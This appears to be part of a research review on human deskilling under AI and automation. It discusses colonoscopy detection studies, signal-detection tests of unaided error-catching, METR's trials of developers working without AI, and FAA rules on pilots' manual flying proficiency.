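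The small number of doctors is a more serious problem. The detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent among the five women, but only from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent among the 14 men, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Much of the overall result therefore depends on a few people, and Budzyń and colleagues warn that they had too few examinations per doctor to judge individuals reliably.

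The journal printed several letters about the study in December 2025. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accepted the finding but interpreted it as "skill reallocation". They argued that when a tool reliably does part of a job, clinicians practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommended that hospitals audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators. In a reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real. They did not discuss withdrawal times or patient mix in that reply.

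Even if the AI caused the whole fall, it might have reduced doctors' effort more than their skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it. The difference would matter a great deal to a hospital that wanted to stop using AI, because a doctor who has stopped looking hard can start again the following week, while one who no longer recognises a flat adenoma has to relearn how.

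### Norwegian doctors after the AI was gone

One way to find out is to switch the AI off for good and keep measuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, with 13 doctors at three Norwegian outpatient clinics. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six were experienced, having already done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Norway's quality register uses this measure because it does not need a laboratory result.

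| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped only the less experienced group. After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end corresponds to a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. The trial is evidence against a large lasting loss in this group, but it cannot exclude a moderate one. The evidence is weaker for the other doctors, three of whom did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. That phase also came on average nearly two years after their first colonoscopy in the study, and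 what they learned in the meantime could have hidden a loss.

A further difficulty is that the AI made no measurable difference to the experienced doctors while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have been unenthusiastic about the software and used it less effectively. Removing the software's boxes would have had little effect on doctors who paid little attention to them.

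The two studies may not conflict. When the Polish doctors were measured without AI, they were still using it on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues think the loss in Poland may have been temporary and may fade once doctors stop using AI. Their figures also show how much patients' reasons for examination, which are missing for Poland, could matter. In the phases without AI, the Norwegian doctors found a polyp of this size in 55 per cent of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 28 per cent of those who came with symptoms.

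Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues (2026), in which detection without AI did not decline after the AI was introduced, and doctors with high detection rates improved faster. A commentary in the journal *Endoscopy*, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, presented this as reassuring, although three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one, and listed time trends, patient mix and season as other possible causes.

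The evidence so far does not show that experienced doctors suffer a lasting loss of skill after some months of using AI in colonoscopy. Their performance may still drop temporarily on days without it, which would matter in an outage because they would examine the first day's patients before they had recovered. Nobody has yet measured what happens after years of using AI on every patient. The Polish doctors had used it for about three months, and most of the Norwegian doctors did roughly 70 to 300 examinations with it. The Finnish accountants, by contrast, had relied on FAMSyst for at least seven years.

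### Cases with known answers

Most of the dispute over the Polish study comes from a weakness in the detection rate, which counts patients in whom doctors found an adenoma but not those in whom they missed one. A lower rate can mean that doctors overlooked more or that there was less to find. Testing doctors on cases with known answers removes this ambiguity.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) proposes a test of this kind for any organisation whose staff check work alongside an automated checker. The test is for a situation in which the checker becomes unavailable and people have to find the errors themselves. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

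The organisation first decides which kind of error its staff must catch, by when, and what information they would still have without the checker. It then collects cases that the staff have not seen and whose correct answers independent judges have established. If real errors are too rare, somebody plants known errors in work that is otherwise verified. The staff judge cases both with the checker and without it. Each time, the assessor records the hit rate, which is the share of faulty cases they flag, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean cases they flag by mistake. A standard formula from signal detection theory combines the two:

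$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the normal bell curve, so that $z(50\%) = 0$, $z(95\%) = 1.645$ and $z(5\%) = -1.645$. $d'$ is zero for someone who flags faulty and clean cases at the same rate, and it rises as people get better at telling the two apart.

The test would be useless unless it also measured false alarms, because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything. A smaller increase in suspicion can also make the hit rate misleading. Suppose a reviewer catches 50 per cent of errors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean cases. If the reviewer becomes more suspicious and flags 20 per cent of clean cases, the hit rate rises to 78.9 per cent, although $d'$ is still 1.645 and the reviewer is no better at telling errors from clean cases. The colonoscopy measures have a similar problem. Pedersen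 and colleagues note that their less experienced doctors may have overestimated the size of polyps, which would move some small ones over the 5 mm threshold and improve the score.

Gan and Gan work through an example with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent in both conditions:

| | Errors caught | $d'$ | $d'^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the checker | 50.0% | 0 + 1.645 = 1.645 | 2.71 |
| With the checker | 91.1% | 1.348 + 1.645 = 2.993 | 8.96 |

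The last column is there because, in the standard model, the $d'^2$ values of independent sources of evidence add. The checker therefore contributes $8.96 - 2.71 = 6.25$, and the remaining 2.71 is what people can do alone. Someone without training for this task would have 0.25, so the staff's trained skill, which Gan and Gan call capability, is $2.71 - 0.25 = 2.46$.

An organisation can state a target in the same units. To catch 90 per cent of errors without the checker, at the same false-alarm rate, its staff would need a $d'$ of $1.645 + 1.282 = 2.926$. That is a capability of $2.926^2 - 0.25 = 8.31$, about 3.4 times what they have, so going from 50 to 90 per cent of errors is much harder than it looks from the percentages.

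The assessor can also score the checker alone on the same cases. If the checker's $d'^2$ is 6.25 but it adds only 4 to the staff's, the staff and the checker may be picking up the same evidence, or people may be deferring to the checker instead of weighing its advice. Repeating this scoring on new work would show whether the checker has got worse, even if no alarm has gone off.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

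Staff who meet the target on the day the checker fails may fall below it before any new training takes effect. Gan and Gan derive a simple rule for this. If a share $q$ of capability survives each period, and training that begins when the checker fails first counts after $L$ periods, the organisation needs a starting capability of

$$K_{\text{start}} = \frac{K_{\text{required}}}{q^{\,L-1}}.$$

In their example, capability falls by 10 per cent each period, training takes four periods to work, and the required capability is 1. An organisation that starts with 1 will have 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 in the next three periods and fall short in all three. If it starts with $1/0.9^3 = 1.372$, it will have 1 in the third period, the last before training works.

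The requirement grows quickly with the delay and the rate of loss:

| Loss per period | Training counts after 2 periods | After 4 periods | After 8 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.43 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.37 | 2.09 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 | 4.77 |

The reserve is smaller in terms of actual detection than it sounds. With 10 per cent loss and a delay of four periods, staff who must still catch 50 per cent of errors in the last period need to catch about 60 per cent in the first. For a target of 90 per cent, they need to start at about 96 per cent.

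This rule connects unaided performance to the time to revert. In the insurance example, the ten remaining claims handlers had to cover for four months before the first recruits could start work. A test on the first day would have measured the handlers' skill then, but not whether it would last. An assessor also has to know how long training takes and how fast capability disappears.

The rule may be too strict about skill decay. It assumes that people who check everything by hand during the interruption gain nothing from the practice they had been missing. Gan and Gan accept that the reserve can be smaller if manual work maintains the skill, if trainees are already on the way, or if the interruption ends early. People leaving, as the Finnish firm's key user did, could be a more important reason for capability to fall during the interruption.

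An organisation can also lower the capability required by delaying decisions, using a second checker, or accepting more false alarms for a while. Catching 90 per cent of errors takes a capability of 4.26 at a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, about half the 8.31 it takes at 5 per cent. The higher rate also flags four times as many clean cases, so accepting more false alarms works only where there is time to look at those cases again.

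### A better checker can leave a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan also ask how much skill an organisation would choose to keep. Their answer comes from a mathematical model with invented values, so it is not evidence about any real workplace. The organisation in the model pays for practice and training and bears the full cost of every error it misses. Its checker is unavailable 20 per cent of the time, and 15 per cent of capability disappears each period. The simulation finds the cheapest policy for each of three checkers that differ only in quality.

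| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker is the most accurate while the checker works and by far the least accurate when the checker fails after a long period without trouble. This is because its staff could prevent very few additional errors by becoming more skilled, so practice is no longer worthwhile. The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and choose it deliberately.

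The organisations choose well by their own standard. Over a long run that includes the interruptions, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 per cent of all errors, while the one with the weakest misses 15.0 per cent. During interruptions, however, the first misses 41.3 per cent and the second 23.0 per cent. The first organisation therefore has a problem only if errors during an interruption are especially harmful, or if someone has promised that people can take over at any time. In the model, backing such a promise with a guarantee that staff can always catch at least half of all errors adds only about 15 per cent to the first organisation's costs and nothing to the costs of the other two.

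An organisation keeps less skill when others bear part of the harm from missed errors. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears only 30 per cent of the damage catches 23 per cent of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50 per cent for one that bears all of it. Many organisations that use AI probably bear only part of the damage, since mistakes often harm a patient or client.

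How far these results apply outside the model depends mainly on the assumption that a better checker makes additional human skill less useful while the checker works. Gan and Gan point out that some tools do the opposite and make expert interpretation more valuable. The recovery in the last column is quick because the simulation assumes that training takes effect in the next period. In an office that needs months to train people, the low figure would last longer.

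The colonoscopy results also bear on the model's assumption that capability falls when people practise less. Gan and Gan write that if unaided performance stays stable despite reduced practice, the loss of capability may be weak for that task. The Norwegian trial could be such a case, but its doctors still steered the camera and looked at the screen in every examination, so the AI may not have reduced their practice by much. An AI system that reads scans or settles claims without a person reduces practice much more.

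### How precise the test would be

For staff at the level of the worked example, a test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases estimates $d'$ with a standard error of about 0.25 and $d'^2$ with a standard error of about 0.8. This is precise enough to distinguish a team that catches half of all errors from one that catches 90 per cent, but not to track a gradual decline. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 5 per cent, unaided detection would have to fall from 50 to about 24 per cent before the difference between two such tests exceeded twice its standard error.

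In the simulation, a capability of 2.46 falls by 0.37 in one period without practice. By the same formula, detecting that loss would take roughly 3,500 faulty and 3,500 clean cases in each of two tests. Gan and Gan recommend waiting longer between tests, using more cases or pooling the results of several people. Pooling would help a large radiology department but not an office with three specialists. Adding clean cases is often the easiest improvement. With 400 clean cases and the same 100 faulty ones, the standard error of $d'$ falls from 0.25 to 0.16.

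Planted errors also test only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, and adding more cases can't fix that. Nobody at the accounting firm, for example, would have thought to plant a missing allocation. The cases should also resemble those that an interruption would bring. If a checker fails because the work has changed, the staff will face unfamiliar cases, and a good score on last year's files may be a poor guide to how well they would do.

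The test also measures only the ability to find errors. It does not measure whether people could do the work themselves or, unless the assessor adds a time limit, how fast they decide. For an organisation that wants to go back to human work, $d'$ is therefore one part of the unaided task share, and applies best to jobs such as auditing, inspection and reading scans.

Gan and Gan describe their protocol as a set of proposed questions, "not a validated checklist". They suggest combining the test with a minimum amount of unaided work and a supervised return for people who fall short, as American rules already require of nuclear reactor operators. They also outline a study to find out whether automation causes the loss. Teams would receive the checker at different times, in random order, and take tests without it before and after. The four Polish centres all installed their AI within 19 days,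 just before the national screening programme stopped. If they had started several months apart, in random order, the researchers could have compared centres with and without the AI during the same weeks.

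## The share of tasks that programmers can still do without AI

Programmers who lost their AI tools would have to write new code as well as find errors in it. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a statement from Google that AI generates about three-quarters of its new code, which engineers then approve. A company in that position could use the share of tasks its engineers complete without AI to estimate how much of the work they can still do themselves.

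### Drawing tasks from the work log

The assessor draws tasks at random from the work log and gives them to the staff who would normally do them, but withholds the AI. A task counts as a pass if the result meets the usual quality standard and takes no more than $k$ times the usual time. The share is then

$$U(k) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, p_i(k)}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $p_i(k)$ is 1 if task $i$ passes and 0 if it fails, and $w_i$ is the weight of the task. Weighting by volume gives every task a weight of 1. Weighting by importance gives more to tasks that would do more harm if nobody did them.

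Suppose the programmers at a payments company do 100 tasks a month. Eighty are small changes to web pages and reports. The other 20 change the software that moves customers' money, and the managers consider each of these six times as important as a small change. Without AI, the programmers finish all the small changes within twice the usual time and none of the payment changes. They score 80 per cent by volume, but only $80/(80 + 20 \times 6) = 40$ per cent by importance. The second figure is a better guide to whether the company could keep operating, but it depends on the weight the managers choose. With a weight of two instead of six, it would be 67 per cent.

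The time limit matters just as much. Suppose 50 of the small changes take up to one and a half times as long as usual and the other 30 take up to twice as long. Fifteen of the payment changes take between two and four times as long, and nobody can do the last five at all.

| Time limit | Share by volume | Share by importance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the usual time | 50% | 25% |
| 2 times | 80% | 40% |
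| 4 times | 95% | 85% |
| None | 95% | 85% |

The same people, on the same day, can score anything from 25 to 95 per cent.

The assessor also has to decide which time counts as "usual". If a task took four hours by hand and now takes one hour with AI, a limit of twice the current time is two hours, and a programmer who can still do it by hand in four hours will fail. Each improvement in the AI would lower the score even if nobody had lost any skill. To track what people can do without AI, the assessor has to base the limit on the original four hours.

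The unaided task share does not measure capacity. In the insurance example, the ten claims handlers could settle any claim at their old speed, so their unaided task share would be 100 per cent, but they could cover only 20 per cent of the daily volume.

### Sixteen developers and a coin flip

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has run trials that come close to this procedure, though their purpose was to measure how much AI speeds people up. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first trial, which recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one.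 They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and earned $150 an hour.

The trial has most of what a measurement of the unaided task share needs. The tasks were real, the developers couldn't choose which ones to do without AI, and other developers typically reviewed the finished code to the project's normal standard. Screen recordings let the researchers check that the developers followed the rules. The main difference from such a measurement is that the developers chose which tasks to put on the list.

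Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI, so these developers did not depend on the tools of early 2025 to get their work done in reasonable time. Yet before the trial they expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Their later estimate implies that work would take 25 per cent longer without AI, whereas the measured times imply that it would take about 16 per cent less time. Programmers who are asked what share of their tasks they can still do without AI could be wrong in the same way, and in either direction.

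### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. It collected data on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026 it announced that it was changing the design because the results had become unreliable.

The main reason, according to METR (2026), was that more developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said in surveys that they had left some tasks off their lists because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

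METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off, though it thinks rising expectations of AI were the main cause. It lists several other problems that it considers less serious:

- Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks.
- Some took on different kinds of task, or produced work of different quality, when they had AI.
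- Developers who used AI agents often did something else while the agent worked, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

The estimates are inconclusive. The returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new developers took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR believes the true speedup is probably larger, because the people and tasks that would have benefited most from AI were missing from the study.

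For the unaided task share, the same gap in the sample makes people look more capable than they are. The tasks that remain are the ones that developers can still bear to do alone. An invented example shows how badly this can mislead someone who repeats the test:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the work log | 100 | 100 |
| Tasks the staff could do unaided | 60 | 45 |
| Tasks they hold back | 30 | 50 |
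| Tasks held back that they could have done | 5 | 5 |
| Score on the remaining tasks | 55 of 70 (79%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |

The real share falls by 15 points, but the score rises by one. The assessor can limit this distortion by reporting a range. If the staff would have failed every task they held back, the share in the first year is 55 per cent, and if they would have passed them all, it is 85 per cent. In the second year the range is 40 to 90 per cent. The range widens as people hold back more tasks, which accurately reflects how little can now be learned from the test. Tasks that people accept but never finish should count as failures, since leaving them out has the same effect as letting people hold them back.

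METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. An employer can more simply assign tasks from its own log, but it would still have to check that people comply. In a pilot for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35 per cent of the programmers told to work without AI used it anyway. With stricter warnings, about 25 per cent still did. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

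### Whether refusal measures dependence

One possible measure is how often programmers refuse to work without AI. Refusals are easy to record, and they are choices people actually make, so they are better evidence than people's opinions of their own skill. Refusals could also rise well before anyone loses the ability to do the work.

METR's figures can't yet serve this purpose. Between 30 and 50 per cent of surveyed developers held back at least some tasks, but METR doesn't report what share of their tasks they held back or how many people declined to join. The two trials are also hard to compare because pay fell from $150 to $50 an hour, and someone who refuses to work without AI for $50 may agree for $150. A company could deal with this by asking each person every year how much extra pay they would want for doing a given task without AI.

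Even that price would rise not only if people lost skill, but also if the AI got better and their skill stayed the same. Most accountants would refuse to add up a ledger on paper, though nearly all of them could do it. One developer from METR's first trial was "torn" about joining the second, wanting to help but also liking to use AI, despite having done such tasks without AI only months before. Refusal is therefore best used as a warning sign and as a record of how many tasks are missing from the test.

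### Cannot, will not, or too slow

A programmer who doesn't complete a task without AI may be unable to do it, unwilling to do it, or so slow that it isn't worth the time. An ordinary pass mark counts all three as the same failure, but they affect a return to working without AI very differently.

Programmers' inability to do a task without AI matters most, because an organisation can't fix it quickly by spending money. Training takes time, and there may be no one left who can teach them, so the inability adds directly to the time to revert. A task can also become impossible for good programmers if no one on the staff understands the code that the AI wrote.

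Slowness mainly raises costs. If every task takes twice as long, the payments company needs about twice as many programmers or has to accept half as much work, and it can calculate both in advance. "Not worth it" is also a comparison with the AI, which is no longer an option after a reversion. Spending a week on a payment change by hand seems absurd when it takes an afternoon with AI, but a company that has lost the AI will probably pay for the week.

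Programmers' unwillingness to work without AI matters least if everyone loses the AI at once, since they couldn't keep using it by changing jobs. It matters more if one company gives up AI while its competitors keep it, because its programmers could leave, as the key user at the Finnish accounting firm did after the managers dropped FAMSyst.

An assessor can fairly easily distinguish tasks that people can't do without AI from those they do too slowly or refuse to do. If people can continue past the time limit and the assessor records when they finish, the assessor can identify the tasks that are only slow. If extra pay persuades people to try tasks they had refused, the assessor can see how many of those they can do. The METR developer who finished none of the tasks without AI may have been unable to do them, too slow or unwilling.

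### A library that nobody had learned

People may be unable to do a task because they never learned it. The best evidence on this comes from the experiment that Shen and Tamkin ran after their pilots. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. All of them could search the web, and half could also use a chat assistant that was able to write the complete solutions. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, and then took a quiz without AI.

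*When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reports average quiz scores of about 50 per cent for the AI group and 67 per cent for the group without AI. Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap is substantial on either figure, and chance is unlikely to explain it (p = 0.010). It was largest on questions about finding faults in code. While working, people without AI ran into a median of three errors, which they had to fix themselves, compared with one in the AI group.

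The AI group was not significantly faster on average, because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. How they used it seems to have mattered. The four who had the assistant write all the code finished in 19.5 minutes and scored 39 per cent. Seven others, who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to work, so the better learners may have preferred to ask about concepts.

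These results don't show skill decay, because the participants knew nothing about Trio beforehand and both groups presumably knew more at the end than at the start. A before-and-after comparison like the one for the Polish doctors would have recorded an improvement in the AI group. The loss appears only when that group is compared with people who learned without AI. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) distinguishes between using skill that people already have and forming new skill, and points out that an experienced professional working with an unfamiliar library is forming new skill. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes Shen and Tamkin's participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience.

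Software companies adopt new libraries all the time, so a company's unaided task share could fall every year even if no programmer forgot anything. The log would contain more and more work that people had only ever done with AI. The accountant who joined the Finnish firm around the time it adopted FAMSyst had likewise only done the work with that software. Such a company also can't count on practice to bring these skills back, because its staff would be learning them for the first time.

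An hour with one library is limited evidence about what happens over years. The participants didn't need Trio for their jobs, and they didn't have to write code in the quiz. Results from other experiments differ on the direction of the effect. Fan describes one with 211 participants in which access to AI raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, mostly among people who used it to explain concepts. Riva and colleagues cite a three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers in which the benefit on a later unaided task went mainly to senior lawyers, while junior lawyers gained nothing on average.

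Observations of competitive programmers also suggest that AI affects some people's learning more than others'. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice website that enforces no limits on AI use. Users who showed signs of relying on AI in practice tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users on the team lists for two major programming competitions. As a check, the study uses contests that prohibit AI, because two people who produce the same work with AI can differ greatly in what they can do alone.

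### Holdout tasks and the rate of erosion

A company can track how fast its share is changing by having staff do a small random part of its incoming work, say 2 per cent, without AI all year. At 500 incoming tasks a month, this gives 120 no-AI holdout tasks a year. If each takes twice as long as usual, the programmers spend about 2 per cent more time on their work. If the true share is 80 per cent, the standard error of the yearly score is 3.7 points, so the share would have to fall by about 11 points before the difference between two years exceeded twice its standard error. The score by importance is less precise, because only about 24 of the 120 tasks would be payment changes. The company can fix this by sampling more payment changes and adjusting the weights.

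Singh and colleagues provide a model that could turn such results into a rate of skill erosion. It is a piece of mathematics and contains no data from real workers. They define a worker's skill $s$ as unaided output, the fraction of a standard workload that the person completes correctly in a given period, so it combines accuracy with speed. The AI's output on the same scale is $\alpha$, and it fails with probability $\pi$. The firm chooses $h$, how much of the work goes through the person. For a worker who is less productive than the AI, skill then changes by

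$$s_{t+1} - s_t = (1-\pi)\,\big[h(\varphi\pi + \gamma) - \gamma\big]\,(\alpha - s_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the rate of erosion and $\varphi$ the rate of learning. (The subscripts for the AI's quality in each period are left out here.) Skill holds steady when $h$ equals $h_{\min}$, the minimum share of human work in *The Institutional Window*.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.9$, $\pi = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\varphi = 1$, and two teams both start with a skill of 0.6. One team leaves all its work to the AI, and its skill falls to 0.546. The other does half the work itself, and its skill falls only to 0.587. In the model, the change in skill is linear in $h$, so the company can extend the line through these two results and find that skill would hold steady if people did about two-thirds of the work. It can do this without knowing the other quantities. The teams do have to be similar at the start, ideally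 because the company assigned people to them at random, and the samples have to be large. Detecting even the larger of the two falls would take roughly 670 holdout tasks per team in each period.

In the model, if workers cannot change employer, the amount of skill a firm would pay to keep depends on how often the AI will fail in the next period, not on how good it is when it works. The firm therefore lets skill decline as failures become rarer. But the failures in the model are temporary interruptions. A firm that might want to stop using the AI permanently has a further reason to keep skill, and would have to add the chance of stopping to $\pi$.

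If workers can change employers, a firm may prefer to let other firms train them. In one numerical example, two identical firms end up with opposite policies. One keeps its workers fully involved and earns 7.47 per worker, while the other leaves everything to the AI, draws on the skill its rival has built, and earns 7.73. A low unaided task share can therefore be profitable for a firm that can hire skilled people when it needs them, as long as its rivals don't need them at the same time.

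Holdout results could also show where the model is wrong. It assumes that skills erode fastest in people furthest below the AI's level, and that anyone at or above that level loses nothing. If the best programmers' scores on holdout tasks also fell, a company could not rely on a few experts to retain the skill without practice.

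## Practice rules and proficiency tests for pilots, reactor operators and missile crews

The no-AI holdout tasks suggested for programmers have older counterparts in aviation and nuclear power. Airline pilots and reactor operators spend much of their time watching machines that rarely fail, but have to take over quickly when one does. Their regulators count how often these workers practise, test how well they perform, or both.

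### What pilots forget

On a modern airliner, an autopilot steers, an autothrottle controls the speed and a computer works out the route, while the pilots program and monitor these systems. Senior officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, estimate that airline pilots use automation for 90 per cent of flight time.

The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a one-page safety alert, told airlines that an analysis of flights, incidents and accidents had found an increase in manual handling errors. It warned that constant use of automation does not reinforce manual skills and could leave pilots less able to recover quickly when an aircraft gets into trouble. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, for example when the workload is low. The alert was only advice, and it did not say how much manual flying would be enough.

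Some manual flying skills seem to last better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots were rusty but could still control the aircraft and read its instruments fairly well. They had more trouble with the thinking manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The FAA says in a summary for pilots that these cognitive skills "erode quickly" without practice. But the 2014 study did not follow pilots over time, so it can't establish how quickly the skills fade.

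In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach, following a fixed path down to the runway by hand. Gan and Gan report that recent flight practice predicted the pilots' performance better than total flight experience or time since flight school. Length of service was also a poor guide to skill at the Finnish accounting firm. But pilots with little recent practice may also differ in age, aircraft or type of route, so the result doesn't show how much an extra hour of practice would help.

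The two studies are compatible because a pilot can become less precise while keeping basic control of the aircraft. Together they suggest that steering practice would keep an approach accurate but might do little to help a pilot who has lost track of where the aircraft is.

Pilots' own accounts of how much they practise are a poor guide to their skill. Michael Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), published by the Flight Safety Foundation, tested 30 experienced airline pilots using only basic instruments. They needed a 4 on a five-point scale to meet the FAA's standard, but their averages ranged from 3.2 for take-offs to 2.4 for holding patterns, in which an aircraft circles while it waits to land. Yet 80 per cent said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. They may have exaggerated, or they may have practised with a flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer,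 which would not have prepared them for this test.

### An estimate that nobody had checked

Three years after the alert, auditors from the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General visited nine randomly selected airlines to see what it had changed. Their report, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), found that the FAA had not determined whether pilots were flying by hand more often and had no method for finding out. Only two of the nine airlines had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot in daily operations. FAA officials said that no industry-wide analysis supported their figure of 90 per cent.

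A small error in that figure would greatly change the estimate of how much practice pilots get. If a pilot flies 70 hours a month with the automation on for 90 per cent of the time, the pilot flies by hand for seven hours. If the true figure is 95 per cent, the pilot flies by hand for only three and a half hours, half as much as the FAA believed.

The airlines' written policies did not show how often pilots flew by hand, so a count was still needed. One airline told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. Its senior managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments, so the pilots can have done very little manual flying even though the policy permitted it.

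Simulator training left the same gap. None of the initial training programmes that the auditors reviewed specified how long pilots had to fly by hand, and one airline encouraged its crews to use full automation in the simulator. Pilots also had to pass regular checks, but could choose among several levels of automation during them. A pilot who conducts such checks for the FAA told the auditors that most candidates "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can", because this makes them less likely to make a graded mistake. The rules allowed this, but it meant that the results showed how well candidates flew with the autopilot rather than by hand.

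The DOT Office of Inspector General recommended that the FAA develop standards for deciding whether pilots get enough opportunity to maintain and demonstrate manual flying skills. The FAA agreed and pointed to a new training rule. The Inspector General's office replied that the FAA had not explained how it knew the new training would be enough, and kept the recommendation open.

### What the FAA has done since

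In the same year, Congress passed a law that, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, required the FAA to give its inspectors guidance on tracking and assessing pilots' proficiency in manual flight. The agency's next alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), was more specific than the first, encouraging airlines to let pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and perhaps entire flights. But it also advised airlines to avoid quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supported the number.

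There is a good case against requiring pilots to fly a set number of hours by hand each month. The FAA wants the captain to weigh the weather, the traffic and the crew's fatigue before switching off the autopilot, but a captain who is two hours short on the last day of the month has a reason to ignore all three. It is also hard to find out how many hours keep a pilot proficient, because researchers would need to compare hours of manual flying with later performance, and most of the airlines in the audit had not measured the hours.

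A quota's usefulness would also depend on what counts as manual flying. The FAA's definition covers manual control of the aircraft's attitude "and/or thrust", so it includes working the throttles while the autopilot steers. Ten hours of working only the throttles would prepare a pilot poorly for losing the autopilot.

The binding changes were to pilot training. From 12 March 2019, American airlines had to train pilots in simulators to fly slowly by hand, cope with unreliable airspeed readings, and recover from stalls and bounced landings. They also had to train and evaluate pilots on hand-flown departures and arrivals. *Perspectives on Overseeing the Safety of the U.S. Air Transportation System* (Scovel, 2019), the Inspector General's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, credited the FAA with taking steps that his office had recommended. Its figure for how much pilots use automation, 90 per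 cent, was still the officials' estimate.

The main guidance now is the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is not binding. It repeats the warning about quotas and adds that many of the exercises pilots must fly by hand are so familiar that they may not measure skill outside those exercises. Every pilot knows, for example, that an approach with one engine out will come up. The FAA recommends adding unexpected scenarios, and suggests a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without the flight director, autothrust or guidance from air traffic control. An earlier NASA study, summarised by the auditors, supports this advice. It tested pilots on abnormal events, both in the predictable form usual in training and in less predictable ones, and found that their training might not carry over well to real flights.

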